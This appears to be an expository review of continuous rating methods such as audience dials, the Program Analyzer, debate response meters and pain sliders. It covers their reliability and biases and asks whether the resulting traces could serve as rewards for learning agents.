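# Continuous rating dials and sliders: how moment-by-moment evaluations are recorded, how they go wrong, and whether they can serve as rewards for agents

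## What a continuous rating trace is

Continuous rating measures how a person's evaluation of something changes as it happens. During a film, a speech or a piece of music, the rater moves a dial, slider or joystick whenever their evaluation changes, and a computer records the control's position at short, regular intervals. The resulting curve is called a rating trace. Communication researchers call the method continuous response measurement and have used it on political speeches, televised debates, health messages and music, according to a review by Winkler and Appel (2024), *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*. Machine-learning researchers think the curve could also serve as a running score for a program that learns by trial and error.

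At the start of every session, the researcher explains what to judge ("How good or bad do you feel?") and what the two ends of the scale mean, and asks the rater to keep the control in the right place at all times. Unlike a questionnaire, the task doesn't prompt the rater for each answer. The rater has to notice a change, decide whether it is worth moving the control, and then move it, all while following the film. The computer samples the control's position whether or not the rater has moved it. Fayn, Willemsen and colleagues (2021) recorded a value every 17 to 33 milliseconds in *Full throttle*, a comparison of rating devices, whereas a well-known 1980 study of married couples kept one average for every ten seconds. Faster sampling doesn't make the rater respond faster, so most of the values in a dense record repeat the one before.

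In an invented example, a viewer watches a one-minute clip while moving a slider that runs from 0 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant), with 50 as neutral. A computer records the slider's position ten times a second, for 600 values in all. The slider starts at 50. A joke comes at second 12, and the slider begins to rise at second 13.5, reaches 75 at second 15 and stays there. At second 30 a character falls down a staircase, and the slider starts to drop at second 31.5 and reaches 20 by second 34. A friend comes to help at second 50, and the slider climbs to 40 between seconds 51.5 and 53.5 and stays there until the end.

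The mean of these 600 values is about 47, slightly below neutral, which describes almost no moment of the clip. Reversing the trace would leave the mean unchanged, although a minute that gets better and a minute that gets worse are different experiences. Winkler and Appel make this point against global ratings in general. The flat stretches are also ambiguous. The record between seconds 15 and 31.5 would be the same whether the viewer's pleasure held steady, the pleasure faded too little to seem worth moving the slider, or the viewer forgot the slider.

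### What the rater judges

The rater in the example reported their own feeling, which nobody else can check. Other studies ask raters how much they approve of a message, which can differ from how it makes them feel. For example, an advertisement may amuse viewers without persuading them. Pham, Hughes and Cohen (1993), in *Validating a Dial-Turning Instrument for Real-Time Measurement of Affective and Evaluative Responses*, tested a dial meant to let marketers distinguish feeling from approval.

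A rater can also trace someone else's emotion, such as that of a person on video. *Tracing emotion* (Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie, 2012) describes such a trace as a record of how the person appears to an observer, and calls it naive to treat it as a measurement of what the person feels. Music research similarly distinguishes the emotion a piece seems to express from the emotion it evokes in a listener; the evoked emotion is much less stable. Cowie and colleagues propose testing traces of apparent emotion by checking whether raters agree. If several people produce similar curves, the curves probably capture something salient in the display. Disagreement is more ambiguous, since the scale may be unsuitable or people may see the display differently.

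The last case is the behaviour of an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, where the rater moves the control to show how well the agent is acting. This judgment is about something outside the rater, and it can often be compared with whether the agent completed its task. It is less clear whether raters keep to the question they were asked. Laurans (2011), in *On the moment-to-moment measurement of emotion during person-product interaction*, reports a music study by Lychner in which listeners traced their "felt emotional response", their "aesthetic experience", or a scale labelled only "more" and "less". These traces were much alike, and only traces of "perceived tension" differed. Laurans suggests that the listeners were mostly reporting how pleasant the music felt, whatever the label. If that carries over from music to agents, raters asked about the quality of an action may partly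 be reporting how pleased they are at that moment.

### Live, during a replay, or afterwards

In live rating, the rater moves the control during the experience. This works well for films and music, where the audience has a hand free and little else to do, but badly for someone operating a navigation device or arguing with a spouse. Laurans describes a trade-off between interference and distance, because rating during the activity disturbs it, while rating later relies on memory.

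Robert Levenson and John Gottman, who studied marriages, dealt with this by using a replay. Their instrument became known as the affect rating dial. Cowie and colleagues think the pair's 1983 paper was the first systematic report of a tracing technique, although Fayn and colleagues date continuous self-report itself to the 1930s, when radio audiences used the Program Analyzer.

The Gottman Relationship Blog's *The Research* describes a 1980 study in which thirty married couples came to the laboratory after at least eight hours without speaking to each other. They talked for fifteen minutes about the events of the day and for another fifteen about a conflict in their marriage, with five minutes of silence before each conversation. Each spouse then returned alone to watch the videotape and rate it with a dial, on a nine-point scale from very negative through neutral to very positive. The researchers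 asked spouses to adjust the dial as often as necessary so that it always showed how they had felt during the conversation. A computer averaged the dial's position every ten seconds, which turns a fifteen-minute conversation into 90 numbers. It had done the same with heart rate, skin conductance and bodily movement during the conversation, so the researchers could compare feelings and physiology over the same intervals.

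Later laboratories shortened the wait between the conversation and the rating, and used different controls. In *Using Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models to Disentangle Affect Processes*, spouses rated themselves immediately after talking by moving a mouse along a nine-level coloured bar beside their own face on the screen. The couples in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation* used a joystick, with −1 (very negative) at the far left and +1 (very positive) at the far right. Laurans filmed people using household products from behind their shoulders, because he suspected that seeing their own faces would embarrass them and distract them from the experience they were remembering.

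Winkler and Appel cite an experiment by Mauss and colleagues in which people rated their sadness and amusement during a film and then, on a second viewing, rated how they remembered feeling the first time. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly, which suggests that people can use a replay to rate their earlier feelings about a film accurately. A quarrel is a harder case, because a spouse watching the videotape sees it from the outside and already knows how it ended.

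Sometimes the rater isn't the person whose experience is being studied. This is common in brain imaging. Of the 33 studies in the table in Saarimäki (2021), *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging*, two list simultaneous ratings, while many rely on ratings from the same people afterwards or from a separate group. With agents, a rating can be live for the rater but arrive after the agent has finished. Someone watching a recording of a robot for the first time rates their impressions as they form, but the robot can't adjust to the feedback until its next attempt.

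Unlike a trace, a retrospective rating is a single judgment of the whole experience, made after it has ended. (Laurans also calls his replay method "retrospective", but it produces a curve.) The single judgment only partly agrees with the trace. When Fayn and colleagues asked people how confusing a film had been overall, the answers correlated with the mean, peak and final value of the same people's traces at between 0.45 and 0.68, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the raters identically. These figures come from only about twenty people per group, so the differences between the results for mean, peak and final value deserve little weight.

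### The control in the rater's hand

The devices differ in ways that affect the numbers.

| Control | Range | When the rater lets go | Dimensions | How the rater finds the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with end stops | bounded | stays put | one | by hand or from markings |
| Slider or throttle lever | bounded | stays put | one per lever | by hand, from the end stops |
| Joystick | bounded | springs back to the centre, unless the model lets users switch this off | one or two | by hand, from the force of the spring |
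| Mouse hovering over a bar or grid | bounded on the screen, no stop on the desk | pointer stays put | one or two | by eye |
| Unbounded tracing tool | no top or bottom | stays put | one | by eye, from the curve so far |

On a bounded scale, a rater who has pushed the slider to 95 for a good scene has only five points left for a better one. RankTrace, a tool from research on computer games, removes the limits, so the rater in effect draws a graph that can always go higher or lower. *PAGAN* (2019) presents an online platform for collecting traces with RankTrace, a bounded tool or a binary one. *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021) acknowledges that, without a common range, the values are harder to use when an algorithm has to predict them directly. The survey *Affective Game Computing* (2023) explains that RankTrace was meant for preference learning, in which an algorithm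 learns which of two moments ranks higher but not by how much, whereas an ordinary reward also needs the size of the difference.

When a rater does nothing, the recorded rating depends on whether the control stays put or springs back. A throttle stays where it was left, so the last rating continues, while a joystick returns to the centre, which is recorded as neutral. Fayn and colleagues mention a joystick study by Sharma and colleagues in which the ratings crowded around the centre of the scale, and they point out that nobody can tell whether the viewers felt neutral or the spring pushed the joystick there. For controls that hold their position, the starting position also matters.

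Scales may be one-sided, from "no sadness" to "great sadness", or two-sided, from negative through zero to positive. A two-sided scale cannot record mixed feelings. In a study by Fayn and colleagues, listeners who said they were more moved by a recitation of a Schiller ballad also tended to report more joy and more sadness. On a single two-sided slider, such a listener might choose neutral, just as a bored listener would. Two one-sided scales avoid this problem but give the rater more to do, and Laurans doubts that anyone can consciously track more than a couple of attributes at once. Moving one hand in two dimensions also causes spurious movement. In a tracking test, the mouse drifted along the dimension that should have stayed still, while paired throttles showed little such drift.

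The rater also needs to know where the control is. A rater can feel a throttle's end stops without looking, but a mouse has none, so the rater must keep glancing away from the film to check the scale. Some designers accept this and make the rating quick to read. FEELtrace, an early two-dimensional tool from Cowie's group, showed the current rating as a large coloured disc, red for negative and green for positive, with a tail of shrinking circles to mark where it had just been. Laurans instead shaped his "emotion slider" so that the movement itself would feel like approval or rejection.

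An experiment by Fayn and colleagues suggests that the rating device affects the trace. Sixty people watched a scene of about three minutes from *The Pursuit of Happyness*, in which the picture was turned upside down for 25 seconds, and rated their confusion on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty used one throttle to rate confusion alone, twenty used two throttles to rate confusion and interest, and twenty rated both with a mouse. Confusion rose in every group when the picture flipped, but the mouse group's confusion ratings were about 11 points higher on average than the one-throttle group's. The two-throttle group differed from the one-throttle group by less than half a point, so the extra question can't explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 21 points), but it would matter to anyone pooling traces from different devices.

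### The vocabulary of rewards

A learning agent works in steps. At each step it receives information about its situation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more frequent. The quantity that training tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less:

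G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after r₁ counts for about 35 percent of its original value.

If a robot gets 1 for delivering a cup and 0 at every earlier step, its reward is sparse. A reward at every step or nearly every step is dense. A retrospective rating can supply only a sparse reward, and the reason to use a dial instead is that its trace can supply a dense one. With a sparse reward, the agent has to work out which of perhaps thousands of actions earned the final score. Deciding which earlier state or action a piece of feedback refers to is called credit assignment. A dense reward narrows the search, provided each rating is matched to the step it refers to. Suppose the robot acts ten times a second and drops the cup, and the rater's slider starts to fall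 1.5 seconds later, as in the invented film trace. By then the robot has taken fifteen more actions, and the low rating is assigned to one that had nothing to do with the drop.

Agents often need far more steps than a person could watch. Researchers therefore use human feedback to train a reward model, a function that predicts the reward for new behaviour, and use its predictions in place of the rater. If the traces contain a systematic error, the model learns it and reproduces it wherever the model is used.

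Four such errors concern the trace itself. Response lag is the delay between a change in the experience and the matching change in the trace. Hysteresis occurs when ratings of the same momentary stimulus differ depending on whether the rater reached it from above or below. Anchoring to the dial position occurs when the control's current or starting position pulls the next rating toward it. Reactivity occurs when the act of rating changes the experience or later judgments of it.

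## Audience dials in broadcasting, advertising and political debates

Radio producers in the 1930s faced a credit assignment problem. They knew from programme ratings roughly how many people had tuned in, but not which scene, joke or announcement those people had liked. Questionnaires after the show added little because listeners remembered only a few parts, and the end better than the beginning. Stopping the show every few minutes to ask questions would have spoiled it.

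### The Program Analyzer

Paul Lazarsfeld directed Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, and Frank Stanton was director of research at the broadcaster CBS. According to *Radio*, an early report in Time magazine, they began building a machine for this problem soon after they teamed up in 1937. The machine became known as the Program Analyzer.

*Listening to the Listener* (Hollonquist and Suchman, 1944) describes a typical session. Ten listeners sat in a studio, each with a green button in one hand and a red button in the other. They held down the green button while they liked what they heard and the red one while they disliked it. If they felt indifferent, they pressed neither. Each button moved a pen on a paper tape that ran at a constant speed, so the researchers could tell to the second when a listener's opinion changed.

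After enough sessions, the researchers counted the presses at six-second intervals and plotted them against the scenes of the programme, with likes above a zero line and dislikes below it. When they played a comedy about a teenage girl to 49 young listeners, 25 liked the beginning of the second scene and 8 disliked it. Twenty-four seconds later, the counts were 20 likes and 14 dislikes.

After every session, an interviewer hung the tape on the wall and asked each listener what had happened at the points where their line moved. In an oral-history interview published in Columbia University Libraries' *Frank Stanton* (2006), Stanton said there was no magic in the recording mechanism. He valued the tape because it showed where opinion shifted, so the interviewer could find out why. Some reasons were impossible to guess. Time's reporter tells of a man who approved of a scene about President Roosevelt's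 fight against polio because it described the fog at Campobello and he was interested in the weather.

Even a strong reaction could be misleading. Listeners pressed the red button when a villain appeared, although they were enjoying the story. Hollonquist and Suchman tried to control what the buttons meant by changing the instructions. They asked some listeners to judge only the content of a drama and others to judge only the production, and found very little difference. Asking about interest instead of liking also produced nearly the same curve. Whatever the instructions, most listeners judged music by whether they liked it, news by whether it interested them, and discussions by whether they agreed. Lychner found something similar with music listeners, and Pham and colleagues addressed the same problem half a century later with their advertising dial.

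The meaning of pressing nothing varied too. No more than 32 percent of the listeners in any test used both buttons. One listener explained that they had pressed red for the parts they disliked and let go for the parts they liked. Among regular listeners to a type of programme, the parts with the most likes tended very strongly to have the least indifference (a rank correlation of −0.98), so indifference from a fan amounted to disapproval. Among people who didn't normally listen, the parts with the most dislikes had the least indifference (−0.96), so indifference was closer to approval. Part of this is arithmetic, because in a group that seldom presses red, anyone who isn't pressing green counts as indifferent. It would still be a problem in a reward, because coding "no press" as 0 would give the same number to a disappointed fan and a pleasantly surprised non-listener.

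The presses also didn't always refer to what was on the air at that moment. In a variety show with ten applause breaks of about ten seconds each, the number of people who "liked" the applause correlated at 0.75 with the number who had liked the act before it. Hollonquist and Suchman called this carry-over. They also found that listeners sometimes rated what they expected to hear. When an announcer led into a commercial with "And now a word about...", the switching to indifference peaked in the first second of the commercial, whereas without a warning it peaked in the fifth. If an agent received such ratings as rewards, some of the reward would be for events that had already finished and some for events that hadn't yet begun.

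The researchers had some evidence that following the curve improved a programme. One series opened with a proclamation in German, which scored −0.40 on a scale from −3.19 (everyone dislikes it throughout) to +3.19. The producers replaced it with an opening in English, which scored +0.57 in the next broadcast tested. A shorter opening with a musical theme scored +0.95 in the one after that. Revising a programme in response to these scores is a slow, manual version of what an agent does with a reward. However, the same instrument was used both to choose the changes and to measure their success, and the scores came from three different broadcasts. It remains open whether more people at home kept listening.

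### From buttons to dials

The Program Analyzer recorded whether a listener liked something, but not how much. Hollonquist and Suchman tried to measure intensity by asking 39 people to jiggle the button for extreme likes and dislikes, while another 40 used the buttons as usual. The two groups ranked the parts of the programme similarly (a correlation of 0.76), but the extra task interfered with listening, and the researchers preferred the simpler version.

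A dial lets viewers show how much they like or dislike something with one movement. According to a history by Wes Breazeale, who worked for a company that makes dials, the Preview House opened in 1965 as a Hollywood theatre with dials built into 200 of its 400 seats. According to Time's *Television*, the survey company invited passers-by on a Los Angeles street corner to a free evening there. As the guests watched new series, they turned the dial clockwise toward "very good" or counterclockwise toward "very dull", and researchers in a control room upstairs saw the combined responses as curves of interest. CBS kept its red and green buttons, but Breazeale cites Gerald Lukeman, chairman of the research company ASI, for the claim that almost every show on its rivals ABC and NBC from the 1960s to the early 1980s was first tested at the theatre. Researchers often tested commercials in the same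 sessions.

Portable systems arrived in the early 1980s, so researchers no longer needed a wired theatre. *Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes a present-day dial group. Up to about 25 people sit in a room, each with a wireless dial, numbered so that the researcher can match it with a questionnaire. They practise on an unrelated video. Then they set the dial to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and turn it throughout the test video to show how far they agree with a statement such as "I trust the speaker". A computer records every dial's value at a fixed interval, for example once a second, and plots the group's mean as a moving line. Advertisers can lay this line over the video and play both back to the group, in an updated form of the Program Analyzer interview.

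Each participant rates only one quality. To measure five components of trustworthiness in a Texas Farm Bureau video, LaGrande, one of Lawson's co-authors, recruited five groups of thirty people and had each group rate one component. Nobody had to watch the video five times, but the study can't compare a person's honesty rating with their sincerity rating because nobody rated both.

Lawson and colleagues also warn that the software records values from every dial that is switched on, even if nobody is holding it. A dial forgotten on an empty chair therefore records 50 for the whole video and pulls the mean toward neutral, unless the researcher finds and deletes its data. Some people who held a dial never moved it, and their data look the same as those from an unattended dial.

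### Televised debates

Political consultants soon wanted the same information about their candidates. Breazeale reports that the pollster Fred Steeper used dials to study the debates between Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter in 1976. In 1992, Bill Clinton's pollster used dials to find individual comments that appealed to voters, and the campaign expanded these into its message. Academic researchers call the method real-time response measurement. The method is attractive because a debate contains hundreds of statements, and a survey afterwards can't show which ones changed anybody's mind.

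In an early academic study in Newfoundland, described in *Continual Response Measurement* (Baggaley, 1987), about two dozen people watched the 1980 debate between Carter and Ronald Reagan at home. They used portable units with buttons marked "Carter", "Reagan" and "Don't know" to show who was "winning the most votes" at each moment. The system took a reading every four seconds, and Baggaley plotted the number of people on each button over time. In the first four minutes, viewers mostly chose "Don't know" or Carter, and they had Carter ahead even before he spoke. Reagan began to gain in the fifth minute and rose sharply in the nineteenth, when he attacked Carter's economic record. Baggaley had asked viewers to guess at other people's votes, so the curves don't show whom the viewers themselves preferred.

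Baggaley cautioned that such a small panel couldn't represent American voters, and that researchers knew little about how to tell a meaningful shift in a curve from a random one. He also found that some raters couldn't use the scale as intended. In one study, Newfoundland fishermen watched a film about the Canadian seal harvest and rated it with four buttons from "Good" to "Poor". The men knew that each choice stayed on until they pressed a different button, but they used almost only the two extremes and kept pressing "Good" when it was already on. They seem to have used the button to applaud particular moments. A second group had only "Good" and "Poor" buttons, each of which counted only while pressed, and had no problem with the task. The first group's record would make a poor step-by-step reward because it continues to show "Good" through stretches the men never meant to praise.

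German researchers compared buttons and dials more directly, using two studies of the second televised debate before the 2002 federal election, one with buttons and one with dials (summarised in Maier 2013, *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages*). Viewers reacted at similar points in both, and the two curves correlated at 0.39 over the whole debate and at up to 0.69 around key moments. Maier takes this as evidence that both devices are reliable, but a correlation of 0.39 is modest, since one curve then accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in the other. The curves could easily diverge between the moments when most people react, because a button returns to zero when released while a dial stays where the viewer left it.

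The evidence that the curves measure what they should is also mixed. Party supporters rated their own candidate higher than the opponent, but they could have done this by turning the dial toward that candidate without listening. The traces also corresponded to viewers' later judgments of who had won, though Maier notes that the correspondence was strong but far from perfect. Averaging a trace over the whole debate gives every second the same weight, while viewers apparently give some passages more weight when they decide who won. An undiscounted return also weights every step equally, because it is the sum of the rewards from all steps.

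The method is more convincing when it is used to answer a question about a single moment. In the 2005 debate, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder ended an answer about his wife's role in the campaign by declaring his love for her. Maier reports that the real-time data showed no particular reaction to the remark, although experts and politicians said it had made a strong impression on viewers.

### Stability and agreement

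If a trace is to serve as a reward, it matters whether the same person would produce it again and whether someone else would produce a similar one. Hollonquist and Suchman noticed that people had personal styles of pressing. Some held a button down for minutes, while others gave many short presses. In a half-hour variety show, the numbers of responses a person gave in the first and second fifteen minutes correlated at 0.62 for likes and 0.81 for dislikes.

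Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, studied the question with dials. They chose thirty video clips, each 30 seconds long, of which half showed dance and half showed landscapes. Twenty-five people turned a dial to show how much they were enjoying each clip from moment to moment. The dial moved a cursor under the picture, which started in the neutral middle. The researchers converted the movements into ten values per second, or 300 per clip. After a break of about fifteen minutes, everyone rated all the clips again in a different order. (Another 25 people only watched the first time, so that the researchers could check whether rating changes the experience, and used the dial only in the second session.)

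A person's two traces of the same clip correlated at 0.65 on average for dance and 0.69 for landscapes. Such correlations can be too high because traces change slowly, and two slowly changing curves can resemble each other by chance. Isik and Vessel therefore also calculated the distance between the two traces, rescaled so that 1 meant identical and −1 meant as different as possible. The average was 0.71 for both kinds of clip. Some raters repeated themselves much more closely than others. After only fifteen minutes, raters may have remembered some of their earlier ratings, so the figures probably overstate how stable a trace would be over weeks.

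Agreement between people was lower. Isik and Vessel correlated each person's trace with the average trace of everyone else. The correlations were 0.35 for dance and 0.52 for landscapes in the first session, and 0.27 and 0.45 in the second. Viewers sometimes turned the dial in opposite directions at the same moment.

Raters matched their own earlier traces better than they matched the average of 24 people. If everybody had responded to the clips in the same way, with a bit of noise, the opposite should have happened, because the average contains much less random error than one person's trace. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences in taste, which more careful rating wouldn't remove.

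People also differed in how much they moved the dial. Isik and Vessel measured the size of the changes within each trace and found that, on a logarithmic scale, the variance between raters was about nine times the variance between clips (0.18 against 0.02). The amount of movement in a trace is therefore better evidence about the rater than about the clip. Twelve of the fifty raters were "fast responders", whose traces moved a lot, and the other 38 were slower "integrators". Questionnaires about mood and personality explained little of the difference. Isik and Vessel couldn't tell whether the fast responders' enjoyment changed more often or they were just more able or willing to report small changes.

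### Why researchers average

Most published curves are averages over a group. The reasoning is that each trace combines a response shared by all raters, which reflects the film or debate, with individual variation from the rater's taste, attention and hand movements. Averaging keeps the shared response, and more of the individual variation cancels out as more traces are included.

A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Let the variance of a single trace be 1, of which the shared part makes up ρ (rho) and the private part makes up 1 − ρ. The correlation between two raters' traces is then also ρ, and this is the reliability of a single rater. If k raters have private parts that are unrelated to each other, averaging divides the private variance by k. The shared part's portion of what remains is

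R = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. R is the reliability of the average, meaning the expected correlation between the mean trace of these k raters and that of another k raters like them. If a single rater's reliability is 0.2, averaging twenty raters reduces the private variance from 0.8 to 0.04, so R = 0.2/0.24 = 0.83. The table gives R for some other cases.

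| Reliability of one rater | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The improvement slows down as the group grows. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, it takes 36 raters to reach 0.9.

Values this low are realistic. Isik and Vessel's agreement figures compare one rater with the average of 24 others, so they are higher than the agreement between two individuals. If all pairs of raters agreed equally well, the first-session figures of 0.35 for dance and 0.52 for landscapes would correspond to roughly 0.15 and 0.30 between two individuals. Hollonquist and Suchman's Program Analyzer data give similarly low values. Two groups of 40 listeners ranked the parts of a variety show with a correlation of 0.91, and two groups of 35 ranked the parts of a drama with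 a correlation of 0.74. Solving the formula for ρ gives about 0.20 and 0.08. These are rough estimates, because the correlations are between ranks of programme parts rather than second-by-second curves, but they show that a group curve can be reliable even when individuals barely agree.

Hollonquist and Suchman also examined how many listeners they needed. For the drama, a sample of 10 correlated at 0.68 with the full group of 70, and a sample of 60 at 0.87. For the variety show, 25 listeners were enough to reach 0.90 with the full group of 80. These correlations are inflated, especially for the larger samples, because each sample was part of the full group. The researchers concluded that a small sample can show which major sections of a programme people prefer, but not how they respond to small items within a section. A reward for individual actions needs this finer detail.

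Averaging also removes only errors that differ between raters. If everybody turns the dial two seconds late, the average of a thousand raters will be two seconds late, yet the formula will give a reliability close to 1.

### What the average hides

If ten viewers put the dial at 80 during a speech and ten others put it at 20, the average is 50, the same as for twenty viewers who feel nothing. The Program Analyzer's inventors avoided this problem by plotting likes and dislikes separately. In some programmes the two rose together, which Hollonquist and Suchman read as a sign of a divided audience. One swing-music programme had announcements that parodied pompous concert notes, and Time's reporter describes two groups of listeners. One group tuned in for the swing and missed the joke, while the other tuned in for the joke and cared little for the music. Averaging the two groups would make the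 programme look mildly pleasant throughout, although each group enjoyed only about half of it.

Researchers who know in advance how an audience will divide can plot separate curves for each group, such as men and women or supporters of different parties. Plotting the spread of the ratings along with the mean shows disagreement even when the groups aren't known in advance. A reward model trained only on the mean would score a divisive action the same as a dull one, which is one reason to train a separate model for each rater and combine their outputs by vote.

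Averaging also distorts the timing and height of reactions. Suppose two viewers enjoy a joke equally and each moves the dial from 50 to 90 for two seconds, one from second 1 to second 3 after the joke and the other from second 4 to second 6. The averaged curve has two bumps that reach only 70. With many viewers and delays spread over several seconds, the bumps merge into one low, wide hill, so a sudden reaction that everybody shared looks mild and gradual. The area under the curve is unchanged, so the sum of the rewards over the episode would be right, but the individual steps would get the wrong amounts. Mixing fast responders with slow integrators would blur the peak further.

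### Raters who can see one another

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, an assumption that fails if the raters influence one another. Hollonquist and Suchman recommended that listeners hold the buttons in their laps so that nobody could see what others pressed. Baggaley mentions that hand-held units have the same advantage over discussion groups, where more assertive members can sway the rest.

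Televised debates sometimes show viewers the audience's average rating as a moving line on the screen. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) experimentally manipulated this line and found that false audience reactions shifted viewers' judgments of the same debate. If those viewers had been holding dials themselves, they would probably have agreed with each other more, and the formula would have counted their shared error as reliability. People who rate an agent together should therefore see the agent's behaviour and their own dial, but not the group's curve.

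## Pain rated minute by minute

Researchers have recorded pain as it happens in two ways. Some ask for a rating at fixed intervals, usually once a minute, and others have the person move a control continuously, as in a dial group. During a medical procedure, the first method produces a few dozen numbers and the second produces thousands. Researchers can also set the temperature of someone's skin and compare the ratings with that known cause, a check that isn't available for films and debates.

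### Prompts during medical procedures

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996), 154 patients rated their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large intestine. Another 133 patients did the same during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopies took between 4 and 67 minutes. Colonoscopy hurt more at the start than at the end, while lithotripsy began mildly and got worse. When patients later rated the total pain, their ratings followed the pain at its worst and at the end, and the length of the procedure made little difference.

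*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) used the same interval in a larger trial, with 682 patients. Its method came from Gottman and Levenson's work on couples, but patients gave their ratings live instead of during a replay. They used a hand-held device to move a marker on a computer screen, along a picture of a thermometer that ran from "no pain" to "extreme pain", or told a research assistant where to put the marker. The computer asked for the first rating 30 seconds after the colonoscope went in and for another every 60 seconds until it came out, and converted the marker's position into a score from 0 to 10. An average procedure of 27 minutes would produce 27 ratings.

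The computer also tracked the marker between prompts, so a patient could report a sudden pain immediately. But patients didn't have to update the marker between prompts, so some may have left it alone until the next one.

The trial tested whether a gentler ending changes how patients remember the procedure. For a random half of the patients, the doctor let the tip of the colonoscope rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which group they were in, and the staff stayed in position so that the patients wouldn't guess. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 in this group and 2.5 in the other, while ratings for the earlier parts were about the same. Averaged over groups of more than 300 people, the ratings therefore picked up a real change in what the doctor was doing. But patients in the same group differed from one another by much more than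 the 0.8-point gap between the groups (the standard deviations were 2.0 and 2.4), so one patient's last few ratings would be weak evidence of which ending that patient had.

### A dial in cold water

Healthy volunteers can rate discomfort continuously. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. In both trials, they turned a dial that controlled a row of lights. One green light was always on, and up to 14 red ones showed the level of discomfort. A computer read the dial five times a second and stored the average for each second, along with the water temperature. The long trial therefore gave 90 ratings per student, while the colonoscopy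 schedule would have given one or two.

After 60 seconds in the same water, the mean rating was nearly the same in both trials, at 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. As the water then warmed in the long trial, the mean fell by 2.65 points, or about a fifth of the scale. Individual ratings followed the temperature less reliably. Eleven of the 32 students did not lower their rating by more than a point, and two of those eleven raised it. Kahneman and colleagues inferred that these students felt little or no relief, although some may have felt slightly better and left the dial alone.

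### Heat at a known temperature

Many laboratories use heat instead, because they can control it more finely. A small computer-controlled plate called a thermode warms a patch of skin on the arm or hand. The person rates the pain with the other hand, often on a slider called the computerised visual analogue scale (CoVAS). In *Sex-Related Effects of Adrenergic Drugs on Conditioned Pain Modulation*, the CoVAS recorded a score every 0.05 seconds during two minutes of heat, and the researchers averaged each person's 2,400 scores. The temperature stayed constant, but they told participants that it might rise, fall or stay the same, so that people wouldn't rate what they expected to feel.

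Pain ratings change even while the temperature is held constant. *Aging Independently of the Hormonal Status Changes Pain Responses* describes a sharp peak of pain that begins when the thermode reaches its final temperature and lasts about 15 seconds. Pain then builds again over the rest of the two-minute test. According to *Temporal Summation of Pain Is Not Amplified in a Large Proportion*, a study of fibromyalgia patients, this second rise is steepest in the last 15 seconds. *Baseline vagal tone and pain reactivity* (2026), a study of women, found the opposite trend. Researchers chose a temperature for each participant that was meant to feel like 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 at the start but fell as the heat continued, and the mean over the whole test was 32. The studies differed in their participants and temperatures, so it isn't clear why the trends differed.

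Pain ratings also diverged clearly from a changing temperature in *Brain oscillations differentially encode noxious stimulus intensity and pain intensity* (Nickel, May and colleagues, 2017). The researchers heated the back of one hand for ten minutes in 39 people. The temperature moved between three levels, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 °C above the point at which each person began to feel pain, and stayed at each level for 40 to 60 seconds at a time. Participants rated the pain by spreading or closing the fingers of the other hand in a device that measured the span, while a red bar on a screen showed their current rating.

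Everyone did this twice, once with each hand, and each person's two sets of ratings were very similar. Careless finger movements should have made the ratings diverge from the temperature differently in each run. Part of the divergence probably reflects real changes in pain over time, since skin and nerves adapt to prolonged heat or become more sensitive to it. Rating habits could also explain the similarity, because someone who tends to let their fingers drift apart would do so in both runs.

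Temperature can't show whether these traces are accurate. A rating that falls under constant heat may accurately record fading pain. *Onset hyperalgesia and offset analgesia* (2020) also found that the same temperature can hurt more just after a rise. But when the temperature is known, researchers can repeat the same stimulus to see whether the person gives the same ratings again.

### How repeatable the ratings are

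In a pilot study for *A virtual experimenter to increase standardization for the investigation of placebo effects*, 33 people rated the same sequence of painful heat twice, with only a wait in between. The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each person gives the same ratings both times and drops if people's ranking changes or the whole group's ratings shift. It was 0.72 for the continuous ratings. For single ratings given afterwards, it was 0.77 for pain intensity and 0.68 for unpleasantness. Continuous ratings were therefore about as repeatable as single ratings.

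The mean continuous rating fell from 46 to 41 out of 100 between the two sequences, while the mean of the single retrospective ratings of intensity hardly changed (54 and 53). The participants may have got used to the heat, with the single ratings too coarse to show it, or they may have followed the pain less closely the second time. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

People also rate pain inconsistently when they rate stimuli one at a time, so continuous rating doesn't cause all of the inconsistency. *Test–retest and interrater reliability of experimental within-subject variability of pain reports* (2024) measured the share of variation in each person's ratings that stimulus strength explained. The average was 53 percent in one session and 54 percent in another, but in the first session individuals ranged from 28 to 82 percent. A researcher training a reward model on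 one person's ratings would want to know where that person falls in this range.

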